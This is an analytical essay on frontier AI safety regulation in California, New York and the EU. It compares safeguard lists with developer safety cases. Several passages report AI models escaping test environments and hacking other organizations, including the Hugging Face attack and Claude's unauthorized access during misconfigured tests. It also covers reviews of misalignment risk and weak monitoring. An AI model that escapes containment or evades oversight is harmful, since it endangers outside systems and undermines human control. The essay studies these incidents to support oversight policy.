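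These weaknesses make it more important whether states can add their own rules. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a weak federal rule on safety frameworks would have applied everywhere, and states could not have added to it. Under the December proposals, California could still require a shutdown capability or an outside audit if the federal regulator did not. Companies would have to follow more than one set of rules, but their safeguards would depend less on a single agency.

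## Why some measures were dropped and some came back

States have been free to regulate frontier AI while Congress has debated, but legislators in California and New York dropped most of the strict rules they first proposed. The table shows the legal force of each measure in five texts.

| Measure | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act | Final EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
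| Shutdown capability | Fixed measure | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Weight security | Fixed measure | Fixed measure | Framework topic | Framework topic | Permitted equivalents |
| Testing | Fixed measure | Fixed measure | Framework topic | Framework topic | Permitted equivalents |
| Ban on unsafe release | Fixed measure | Fixed measure | Framework topic | Framework topic | Permitted equivalents |
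| Outside audit | Fixed measure | Not listed | Framework topic | Framework topic | Permitted equivalents |
| Published framework | Fixed measure | Fixed measure | Fixed measure | Fixed measure | Permitted equivalents |
| Incident reports | Fixed measure | Fixed measure | Fixed measure | Fixed measure | Permitted equivalents |
| Whistleblower protection | Fixed measure | Not listed | Fixed measure | Not listed | Recommendation |

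No measure in the EU column is mandatory, because a company can decline to sign the code and meet the AI Act's duties in another way. The code's version of a release ban is a risk limit that the company sets for itself, and its outside checks are mainly evaluations of the model rather than audits of the company. The code mentions protection from retaliation only as an example of a healthy attitude to risk.

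### The opposition to SB 1047

Anthropic clearly influenced the text of SB 1047. In July 2024 it told Senator Wiener that it would support the bill if he amended it. It wanted each company to write its own safety plan and the state to penalize companies mainly after a catastrophe, when a court could consider whether a poor plan had contributed. Under its proposal, the state would have acted before any harm only if a company had no plan, ignored its plan, lied about it, or posed an imminent danger. Anthropic also asked legislators to drop the new state agency that would have overseen developers.

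The August amendments met several of Anthropic's July requests, but they gave the company more of what it wanted on enforcement than on the list of safeguards. Legislators kept the shutdown duty, the release ban and the annual audit. On August 21, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain of it. SB 53, a year later, was much closer to what the company had requested.

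Other companies still opposed the bill, including OpenAI, which argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Among academics, Fei-Fei Li opposed the bill, while Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award for their work on neural networks, supported it. Several Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto it, partly because they thought the science of testing and securing advanced models was too young to support its requirements.

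Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where models were used. It would have applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, but would not have covered a small model making important decisions in a hospital. He asked for rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

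Newsom's objections to SB 1047 were about its scope and the evidence behind it. He did not argue that a shutdown capability was useless or that companies should leave their model weights unprotected. His point about small models could also have supported covering more models rather than none. When he signed SB 53 a year later, he accepted the same computing threshold, which suggests that he cared more about the burden of the duties than about how the bill selected models.

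### The expert report behind SB 53

Newsom asked Li to help lead the group of experts he convened after the veto. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), drew on "empirical research, historical analysis, and modeling and simulation", which addressed his complaint about evidence. The group favored a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would choose and disclose their own safety practices and outsiders would check their claims.

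Ziosi and colleagues explain the reasoning as a response to an "evidence dilemma". If legislators act too early, they may lock in policies that don't work, but if they wait, they may expose the public to serious risks. Disclosure addresses this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. On this view, SB 53 was meant to be a first step, and a framework topic could become a stricter duty once the state had more evidence.

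GovTech noted that the report also came out while Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws. The experts argued that states could tailor their own policies and still leave room for federal action. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. Eight days later, Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was adding the group's recommendations to SB 53.

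The expert report explains why SB 53 relies on disclosure, but not why the bill lost its audit. The experts had recommended third-party assessment, and Wiener's bill included an audit until legislators removed it to address opposition. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, for the San Francisco Public Press, that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill.

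*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) criticizes the late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection. "Illusion" is too strong a word for members of a company's safety team, who can sue if the company punishes them for a protected report, but it is fairer for outside contractors, whom the amendments left out.

### Hochul's terms in New York

Governor Hochul gave two reasons for rewriting the RAISE Act. She wrote in her approval memo that its obligations lacked "adequate specificity", and she said when announcing the signing that New York was building on California's law to create "a unified benchmark" among leading technology states.

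The second reason fits the result much better than the first. The amended act mostly removes the requirements that Hochul had found vague, and lets a new state office decide whether to make the remaining duties more precise.

Hochul was also under pressure from Washington. On December 11, 2025, eight days before she signed the act, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. A political group whose funders included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president was already campaigning against Alex Bores, the act's Assembly sponsor, who was running for Congress.

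The sponsors described the outcome as a victory. Bores said that they had defeated last-minute attempts to kill the bill and raised the minimum standard for AI safety laws. Transformer reported that Hochul had first proposed replacing the whole text with California's. The final text set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than that proposal and added an office with power to make rules, but it dropped the duty of care and the ban on unsafe releases that were in the bill passed in June.

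### Bargaining over the EU code

The EU code changed direction more than once as both sides commented on it in public. The second draft added numerical targets after people asked for more concrete measures, and the third draft dropped the targets.

Companies objected most to outside checks and to anything they thought went beyond the AI Act. In February 2025, Joel Kaplan of Meta said the company would not sign the code as it stood, and Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, called it a step in the wrong direction. CCIA Europe, a trade association for large technology companies, complained that the third draft still included burdensome external risk assessments. The final code narrowed the external assessment requirement to model evaluations.

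Civil society groups and members of the European Parliament wanted a stronger code and protested when the third draft moved some risks, such as large-scale discrimination, to an optional list. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also complained that model providers had better access to the drafters than other participants. These critics only partly succeeded. Discrimination is not among the four risks that every signatory must assess, but signatories must consider fundamental rights when they look for other risks.

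The code kept more of its safety measures than the American bills did, probably because companies had less to gain by defeating it. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, its duties disappeared. Without the code, the AI Act would still have required companies to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks and protect their weights, but with less guidance on how to do so. Companies therefore had a reason to negotiate a text they could accept.

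### Four possible explanations

Cost to developers explains some of the changes. A release ban could cost a company months of sales, and companies accepted the published frameworks partly because they already had them. But cost doesn't explain why cheap measures were dropped. A company can arrange to shut down the copies of a model on its own servers for far less than it spends on training. An annual audit would also be a small expense for a company that spends more than $100 million to train a model. Whistleblower protections cost little for a company that doesn't intend to retaliate, and New York left them out entirely.

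Cost explains the pattern better when combined with the risk that someone else will judge a company's safeguards inadequate. SB 1047 would have let a court decide whether weight security was reasonable or whether a release was too dangerous. The state can enforce SB 53's fixed measures without making either judgment, because it needs to know only whether the company published a framework and followed it, reported an incident, or retaliated against an employee. The shutdown requirement doesn't fit this explanation, since an inspector could check it fairly easily. It may have been dropped because the fight over open weights had given it a bad reputation, even though the final text of SB 1047 no longer covered downloaded models.

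Weak evidence that a safeguard works could explain why the release ban and the audit were dropped. Nobody had a reliable way to estimate the probability that a model would contribute to a catastrophe, and few auditors had examined a frontier developer. Weak evidence doesn't explain well why weight security was dropped. Banks and governments have long used encryption and access limits to protect valuable files, and the EU code lists many controls that drafters could have chosen from. Nobody had shown that publishing a safety framework prevents disasters either, but legislators kept frameworks because they would produce evidence.

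The fear that rules will go out of date best explains the changes to the EU code. A requirement that 80 percent of evaluations be state of the art, or that every company reach a particular RAND security level, might suit one generation of models and not the next. That fear is a less convincing reason for vetoing SB 1047, which mostly required "reasonable" or "appropriate" measures and left the methods open, so its requirements could still apply as technology changed. The part of the bill most likely to go out of date was the threshold of 10^26 operations, which survived in California, New York and Illinois.

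Pressure for uniform law best explains the outcome in New York, where legislators copied most of California's text. But they left out the whistleblower section, so uniformity was not their only aim. Illinois also departed from uniformity by adding an audit. Nor does uniformity explain the veto of SB 1047, because no other state had a comparable law at the time. OpenAI had argued for a federal approach, but Newsom rejected that argument in his veto message. He wrote, "A California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act.

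Of the four explanations, the burden a measure imposes, financial or otherwise, fits the most cases. On that explanation, the pattern might reverse if a governor stopped trusting companies to judge their own safeguards, since the governor would then have less reason to keep the state from judging them.

### Newsom changes course

On September 18, 2026, almost two years after the veto, Newsom ordered state agencies to study several ideas that he had rejected or that legislators had since removed. Kuang's CalMatters article, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026), described the order as reviving parts of the vetoed bill.

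In California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Governor Newsom gave as reasons apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that had defeated companies' security protocols and hacked other companies, in some cases without anyone noticing for months. He also said that people in the AI industry, including company leaders, were asking for slower development and stricter rules, and that Congress and the president had failed to act.

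The order gave the state's Government Operations Agency until November 16 to recommend changes, and required it to consider at least four:

- placing independent verification organizations inside large developers' labs to carry out regular audits and evaluations;
- having outsiders verify companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing checks that it works;
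- expanding the definition of a reportable incident to include more losses of control.

California had already begun to address the shortage of auditors. Earlier that month, Newsom had signed SB 813, which sets up a system for certifying independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. The agency must publish the application requirements for verification organizations by May 1, 2027. The state was now trying to create the profession well before 2030, when legislators had wanted the audits in SB 53 to begin.

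The agency released its report on November 18. Its four outside advisers were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor. According to the governor's office in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing while companies train, release and use their models. Companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting a model down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

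The report also goes beyond the order's four questions by recommending that the state be able to cap recursive self-improvement. Newsom accused Trump of leaving regulation to the companies and "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". That criticism partly applies to SB 53, which Newsom signed.

Worry about self-improving AI had grown quickly that autumn. Hashim and colleagues traced it to reports from Anthropic and OpenAI on how much AI was speeding up the companies' own research. They quoted Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, who saw "something like a one-third chance" of superintelligence within a year if development continued on its current path. People in Sacramento can doubt that estimate and still see a problem with a law that lets companies file most of their internal risk summaries every three months.

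Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January 2027, promised to work with legislators on Newsom's AI safety recommendations, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Newsom also urged Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum.

### AB 1 puts evaluators inside companies

Legislators introduced a group of AI bills on December 7, 2026, the first day of the new session. The closest to SB 53 is AB 1, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat. Her page on the bill, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), says it was unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the attack on Hugging Face, had met SB 53's reporting threshold. The public knew about recent losses of control largely because companies chose to disclose them.

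| Subject | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Test for the heaviest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual spending on frontier AI research and development above $100 million |
| General deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline when lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| Outside oversight | Framework topic | Evaluators inside large developers, assigned by the state |
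| Emergency powers | None | Office of Emergency Services can issue orders |

The spending test would close the gap in SB 53 for startups that spend heavily but earn little. The new computing threshold, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gives in *RTFB*, is the same as the EU's.

Developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk both before using it internally and before releasing it. The state would assign the evaluators, whereas developers in Illinois choose their own auditors.

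An emergency order could require a company to contain an incident or disclose information about it. The shutdown clause in SB 1047, by contrast, required developers to be able to stop a model but mostly let them decide when to do so. AB 1 gives part of that decision to the state, and the federal AI Kill Switch Act takes a similar approach.

### SB 27 limits computing for AI research

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, goes much further. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, frontier developers would have to publish monthly reports on their models and on how they divide computing power between safety research and making AI more capable. Independent evaluators would check the reports. The Office of Emergency Services could limit model deployment and make companies do more research on risks.

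Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving labs and that an office would adjust the bill's caps on computing power every quarter. According to Mowshowitz, the bill also sets minimum spending on safety and security and delays the use of new models for AI research. The state could eventually limit how fast or how far capabilities grow.

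If a law caps the share of computing a lab can use for AI research, the lab can still expand that research by adding chips. Suppose a lab has 500,000 chips and uses 300,000 for AI research and the rest to serve customers. A 40 percent cap would cut its research to 200,000 chips. If the lab then doubled its total to a million, the same cap would allow 400,000, more than it used before the law. The state would have to lower the cap to 20 percent to keep research at 200,000 chips. Quarterly adjustments make that possible, but officials would need accurate figures and the will to keep tightening the limit.

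The lab could also argue about what counts as research. Training a new model for customers may teach its engineers how to build the next one, and an agent that writes software for a customer's product might also improve the lab's training code.

Senators proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI in the same package as SB 27, as KTVU reports in *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports more than a dozen AI bills in all, including one that would make developers criminally liable if their models escape human control.

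### What changed minds, and what critics say

Becker's explanation is that AI's "capabilities are outpacing our ability to control it". He told reporters that people at AI companies had privately described how frightened they were. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke beside him, blamed competition. He argued that companies know of basic safety practices that would help but won't risk falling behind to carry them out. If he is right, a disclosure law has limited value, because companies already know what would help and competition keeps them from doing it. A rule that binds all the leading labs would at least slow each company's rivals too.

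Irene Liu of Stanford Law School gave Focal News two other reasons: the companies are in California, and the federal government is not acting. State Attorney General Rob Bonta, who is sponsoring both bills, has also sued OpenAI, according to White. He accuses it of failing to secure and monitor the models that hacked Hugging Face. The lawsuit may show how much the state can do under existing law.

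The incidents are good evidence that models can cause harm outside their test environments, but weaker evidence that the proposed safeguards would have prevented that harm. An evaluator inside OpenAI might have insisted on better isolation before the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, or might have missed the flaw, as the company's engineers did. The argument for computing limits depends even more on a forecast, because recursive self-improvement has not yet happened.

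Mowshowitz supports both bills but wants legislators to fix technical problems in AB 1. A year ago he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 because he feared officials would carry it out badly or too aggressively, but he now thinks the danger is urgent enough to accept that risk. An OpenAI employee who writes under the name Roon likes AB 1 but worries about the fractional limits on computing in SB 27. Several other employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have welcomed the bills, speaking for themselves rather than their companies.

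Critics will probably also call the bills regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect large companies from smaller competitors. This objection is weak against SB 27, whose limits would slow the leading labs but not smaller ones. It is stronger against AB 1 because the lower computing threshold would cover more developers, although the heaviest duties would still depend on spending.

Much of the computing California wants to limit is in other states, which is a harder problem. Companies could challenge its power to decide how they use a data center in Texas, and Congress could override the law. The state's emergency office would also need specialists who can judge whether a lab has classified its research honestly. The legislature begins its main work on January 4, 2027, and Becerra, rather than Newsom, will decide whether to sign whatever it passes.

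## Whether lists produce paperwork or a useful floor

California's new bills would lengthen the list of things a frontier developer must do. Critics think such lists mostly produce documents, while defenders think they set a minimum that even a careless company has to meet.

### The case that lists produce paperwork

The critics' argument has three premises: companies put their effort into what an inspector can see, a list locks in the methods that were current when it was written, and a company that has done everything on the list has no legal reason to do more.

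The first premise doesn't account for visible safeguards that are also good ones. An inspector can see a lock on a server room as easily as a safety plan. Critics can reply that documents are usually the cheapest visible thing to produce, so a company under pressure will produce them first. This reply is convincing when the law requires a document, as SB 53 mostly does, but much less so when an inspector can test the safeguard by trying to get past it.

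A search that Anthropic ran in 2026 illustrates the second premise. It covered about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other sources, and looked for signs that the company's models had reached the internet without permission. If an older law had required staff to read every transcript, at five minutes each, the work would have taken about 20,000 people a year. Defenders of lists can answer that a law could require the search and leave the method open, and that some methods, such as encryption, have been good practice for decades. But general wording needs more interpretation, which reduces the advantage of having a list.

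The leading developers took many safety measures before any law required them, which is a reason to doubt that they would stop at a legal minimum. Companies also have a legal reason to do more than a list requires, because American courts usually treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof. Critics reply that companies drop voluntary measures under competition. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange on this point between Nathan Calvin of Encode and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin complained that the company's latest safety policy had abandoned its commitments to slow or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

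That example supports the critics' view of how companies behave, but it is a poor argument against lists, because a company that retreats from its voluntary commitments will retreat further if the law sets no minimum.

### The case for a floor

Defenders of the lists argue that a law binds even the least careful companies, including those that would never volunteer. Twenty companies had promised by late 2025 to publish frontier safety policies, but only twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). At least eight had therefore not kept a promise that took little effort to keep.

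However, the least careful company may be too small for the law to cover, or may decide that a $1 million fine is cheaper than the safeguard. Defenders can say that these are faults in the thresholds and penalties, which legislators can amend without changing the list. That is a fair reply for companies a state can regulate, but not for a developer abroad that does no business there.

Defenders also assume that inspectors can check a list quickly, but a quick check may show only that a safeguard exists. A shutdown procedure can look fine on paper and fail because the one engineer who understands it is on vacation. An inspector could check for this by ordering an unannounced drill and timing it. Few safeguards are this easy to test, but testing those few quickly would leave more time for the rest.

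Defenders say that a list gives courts and auditors a definite standard to apply. But a company can comply with the wording of a rule and still defeat its purpose. For example, a company required to encrypt its model weights could store the key on the same machine. The usual remedy is to back up the list with a general duty of care, so that courts can apply the list to clear violations and the duty to evasions.

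In their September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other groups wrote that neither lawmakers nor the public could tell whether companies were following "even their own commitments". Their complaint about disclosure without binding standards resembles the critics' complaint about paperwork, though the groups concluded that the law should require more.

The two sides are partly arguing about different laws. The paperwork criticism applies best to laws that list topics a developer's safety framework must address, while the claims about a useful floor apply best to laws that require fixed measures, such as encryption or a shutdown capability. Even if SB 53, which takes the framework approach, failed, a rule requiring one of those measures might still work.

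### Evidence from other industries

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) is an influential account of laws that require companies to plan. A regulator can require companies to use a particular technology, achieve a particular result, or plan how they will manage a risk. The paper argues that planning rules suit industries in which companies differ too much for one technology to work for all of them and regulators can't easily measure results. Food safety is one of its examples.

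Frontier AI fits the second condition well, because nobody can count the catastrophes that a safeguard prevented. It fits the first only in part. A few companies train similar models on similar chips, so a regulator could name some security measures that would suit all of them. A single set of tests would be harder to name, because new models keep gaining new abilities.

Planning rules have worked in at least one field. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear studied about 31,000 American manufacturing plants. Toxic releases fell more at plants covered by the pollution-planning laws that 14 states adopted in the 1990s than at other plants. The plants reported their own releases, which is a weakness of the data. More importantly for AI, a plant manager can weigh the chemicals and try to reduce the total, while a developer has no similar measure of catastrophic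 risk.

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, launched in 2014, is a short list of technical controls covering firewalls, secure settings, access control, malware protection, and software updates. Researchers at Lancaster University chose 200 known vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet with widely available tools. They concluded that the controls would stop or limit attacks on nearly all of them. This suggests that basic controls would protect an AI company from unskilled attackers, but it is little evidence that they would stop a foreign intelligence service.

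#### New York City's audits of hiring software

A New York City law shows how a requirement that looks easy to check can fail. Since July 2023, employers using certain automated hiring tools have had to get an independent audit for race and gender bias every year, post the results online, and tell applicants about the tool. For the paper *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched 391 employers' websites for audit results and notices in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each.

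The study found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13, or about 5 and 3 percent of those it examined. The others may not have broken the law, because it applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two companies could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its hiring meets any of the law's conditions.

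Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call the result "null compliance" because they could count the employers that complied but not those that should have complied and didn't.

The published results also looked surprisingly good. Auditors divide the rate at which a tool selects each group by the rate for the group it selects most often, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Only 9 of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. But in a companion study, auditors told interviewers that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

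The employers had a reason to hide bad results. The city's law doesn't require any particular ratio, but a low one could help someone bring a case under other discrimination laws. The maximum penalty for not posting an audit is about $550,000 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more.

Even a published audit might miss discrimination. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) adds that official guidance doesn't distinguish between results for a single position and results for all positions together. A tool that favored men for engineering jobs and women for office jobs could look fair if an auditor combined the results for both.

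The state comptroller's audit in December 2025 called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same group, according to AI Audits USA, a website about AI audits. The number of published audits did grow, and by early November 2024 Gerchick et al. (2025) could collect 44 reports covering 116 audits.

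The problem of scope only partly applies to frontier AI, because New York's law covers many employers while the frontier laws cover a few large developers that regulators can name. A developer can't easily avoid attention by staying silent, but outsiders may be unable to confirm how much computing power it used for a particular model.

The incentive to hide bad news carries over more directly, because a developer that writes a frank account of its model's dangers may be creating evidence for a future lawsuit. SB 53 doesn't require a good result either, and Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that it gives the state no systematic way to check compliance. The state has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

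### Evidence from frontier developers

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues) is the most extensive comparison of company practice with the EU code. It came out in July 2025, a day after the final code. The researchers searched the public documents of over a dozen companies for passages relevant to each safety and security measure in the third draft. For most measures, they found such passages from at least five companies.

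This is good evidence that the drafters weren't inventing unfamiliar duties, but weak evidence about safety, because a passage in a company's policy doesn't show that anyone carried it out. Stelling and colleagues say they did not assess legal compliance. The study also can't show whether the code changed anything, because the companies wrote these documents before it applied to them.

SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and no study has yet established how well companies comply with it. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 guide to implementing the law, with Scott Singer as lead writer, treats some basic choices as still open, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

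#### Missing risk tiers

Outsiders can check a company's releases against its published framework. In May 2026, OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires. The company promised to assess each new model for four dangers, including loss of control, and assign a risk tier from one to three for each danger. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, found no such tiers in the documents for OpenAI's next three major releases. It accused the company of at least three violations of SB 53, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

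OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had published assessments under a separate internal policy, and these rated its new Astra model "critical", the highest level, for cyber risk. But the Midas Project says this policy doesn't include an assessment for loss of control.

The dispute supports the defenders in one respect. OpenAI had made a definite promise, so a small nonprofit could check it against public documents. It couldn't have done this if the company had promised only to "consider" the risk of losing control. But the nonprofit could check only the paperwork here, because outsiders can't tell from the missing tiers whether OpenAI failed to make the assessments or made them and kept them private.

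Anthropic also has two documents, its own safety policy and a "frontier compliance framework." Calvin accused it of being the first company to add a weaker framework of this kind alongside its policy, and said the framework had no binding provisions on the company's internal use of its models. Amodei again defended the company by saying it needs flexibility.

A company may have good reasons to experiment with rules that it doesn't want a court to enforce. But if the law enforces whatever a company writes, the company has a reason to write one document for the state and another for its staff, as critics of framework topics would predict. A fixed measure removes that choice because the company doesn't write the requirement.

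#### What the 2026 incidents suggest

SB 53's rule on incident reports is a fixed measure, but its scope was too narrow for the first serious test. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Senator Wiener called the omission a mistake. After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

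Anthropic's incidents are a better argument for a list. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four occasions on which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were set up incorrectly and the connection was real.

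An inspector could have found this fault by trying to open a website from inside the test environment. Requiring that check before every hacking test would have taken very little work and would probably have prevented all four incidents, which resulted from a careless mistake. It might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models were capable enough to get out of their environment by exploiting security weaknesses.

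Anthropic's first search for such incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It missed some transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed these in August while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator, and found the fourth incident. A later, larger search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Anthropic discovered the gap in its first search because it had to show records to METR, and it did so before METR had judged anything.

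### What happens when a company argues its own case

Some critics of lists would rather have developers make a safety case, which lets them choose safeguards to suit each model. Anthropic's risk reports are among the best examples of how this might work. The August *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight claims to build its argument about the danger that a model has harmful goals of its own. Two of these are that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that severe, pervasive misalignment (harmful goals across many situations) is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

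Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

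The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it did not remove anything.

METR (2026) had found similar problems in a May review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and question framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests, and said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone.

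In November, METR reviewed the newer report's section on the same danger, this time with much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers.

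So an open-ended argument can reach a reasonable conclusion from poor evidence, and it may take an expert with private access to notice. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' current claims about loss of control are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra thinks evaluators should first produce and publish much more evidence, which researchers could then use to develop shared standards.

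Her argument is a problem for both sides, because if researchers don't yet know how to measure the risk, a legislature can't write a good list for it and a company can't make a convincing safety case. But METR's reviews also show an advantage of asking for reasons. The reviewers spotted the missing answer in the survey because they could examine how Anthropic had reached its conclusion. If they had used a checklist that covered only whether the company had surveyed its staff, they would have marked that item as met.

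### A short list and a safety case

A law could combine a short list of fixed measures for every covered developer with a safety case for everything else. SB 1047 came fairly close, with fixed measures and a general duty of care. The EU code requires named security controls and a model report, but lets signatories replace most of the controls.

The list should include only measures that reduce harm and that a competent inspector with access could verify without having to trust the company's judgment.

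| Safeguard | Can a stranger verify it? | Does having it reduce harm? | Best place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown capability | Yes, with a timed drill | Yes, for copies the developer controls | List |
| Encryption and limits on access to weights | Yes, by checking keys and accounts | Yes, though less against states | List |
| Isolated environments for hacking tests | Yes, by trying to get out | Yes, especially against mistakes | List |
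| Incident reports | Partly, by comparing them with company records | Yes, if someone acts on the warning | List |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Partly, through interviews and court cases | Yes, if staff trust it | List |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | The test, yes; its quality, only with expert judgment | Only if the test is good and affects decisions | Both |
| Refusals and filters | Only against the attacks the stranger tries | Depends on the model and the attacker | Safety case |
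| Decision to release | The decision, yes; whether it is right, no | Yes, if it is right | Safety case |
| Published framework | Yes, by reading it | Little by itself | Supporting document |

A published framework passes the first half of the test more easily than any other measure in the table, which may be why so many legislators like it. CSIS counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among those that take this approach. But a framework reduces harm only if it changes what the developer does. China's numerical tests for chatbots have a similar limit, because an inspector can count how often a chatbot refuses without learning whether the model could help make a weapon.

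Capability tests belong in both the list and the safety case. The list can require a developer to run the tests, keep the records and give outside evaluators proper access. How much effort the tests need depends on the model, so the developer should have to show in its safety case that the testers tried hard enough.

Each rule should describe something an inspector can test. For example, a rule could require a developer to be able to stop every copy of a model on its own servers within 30 minutes. The time limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but the developer would know what to build, and the rule wouldn't depend on a particular technology. Legislators could then review the list every year or two and remove items that are no longer useful.

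The main danger of this design is that officials might check the list and neglect the safety case. They will usually have too few experts, and counting accounts is easier than judging an argument about a model's hidden goals. A company could also make a weak plan look safe by advertising that it had passed the inspection, as a readable audit summary can. Keeping the list short would help a little, but forbidding release until an independent reviewer had examined the safety case would help more.

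The law would then have to specify whether a company can release a model when reviewers accept the company's conclusion but not its evidence, as METR did in May. Allowing release would give the company little reason to improve its next report, but forbidding it would sometimes block a model that is probably harmless.

Temporary approval might be a reasonable compromise. In October, METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic mainly because its models had limited capabilities, which might not be true of the next one. Approval on those grounds could expire when the developer builds a significantly more capable model, and the developer would then have to show that its safeguards work.
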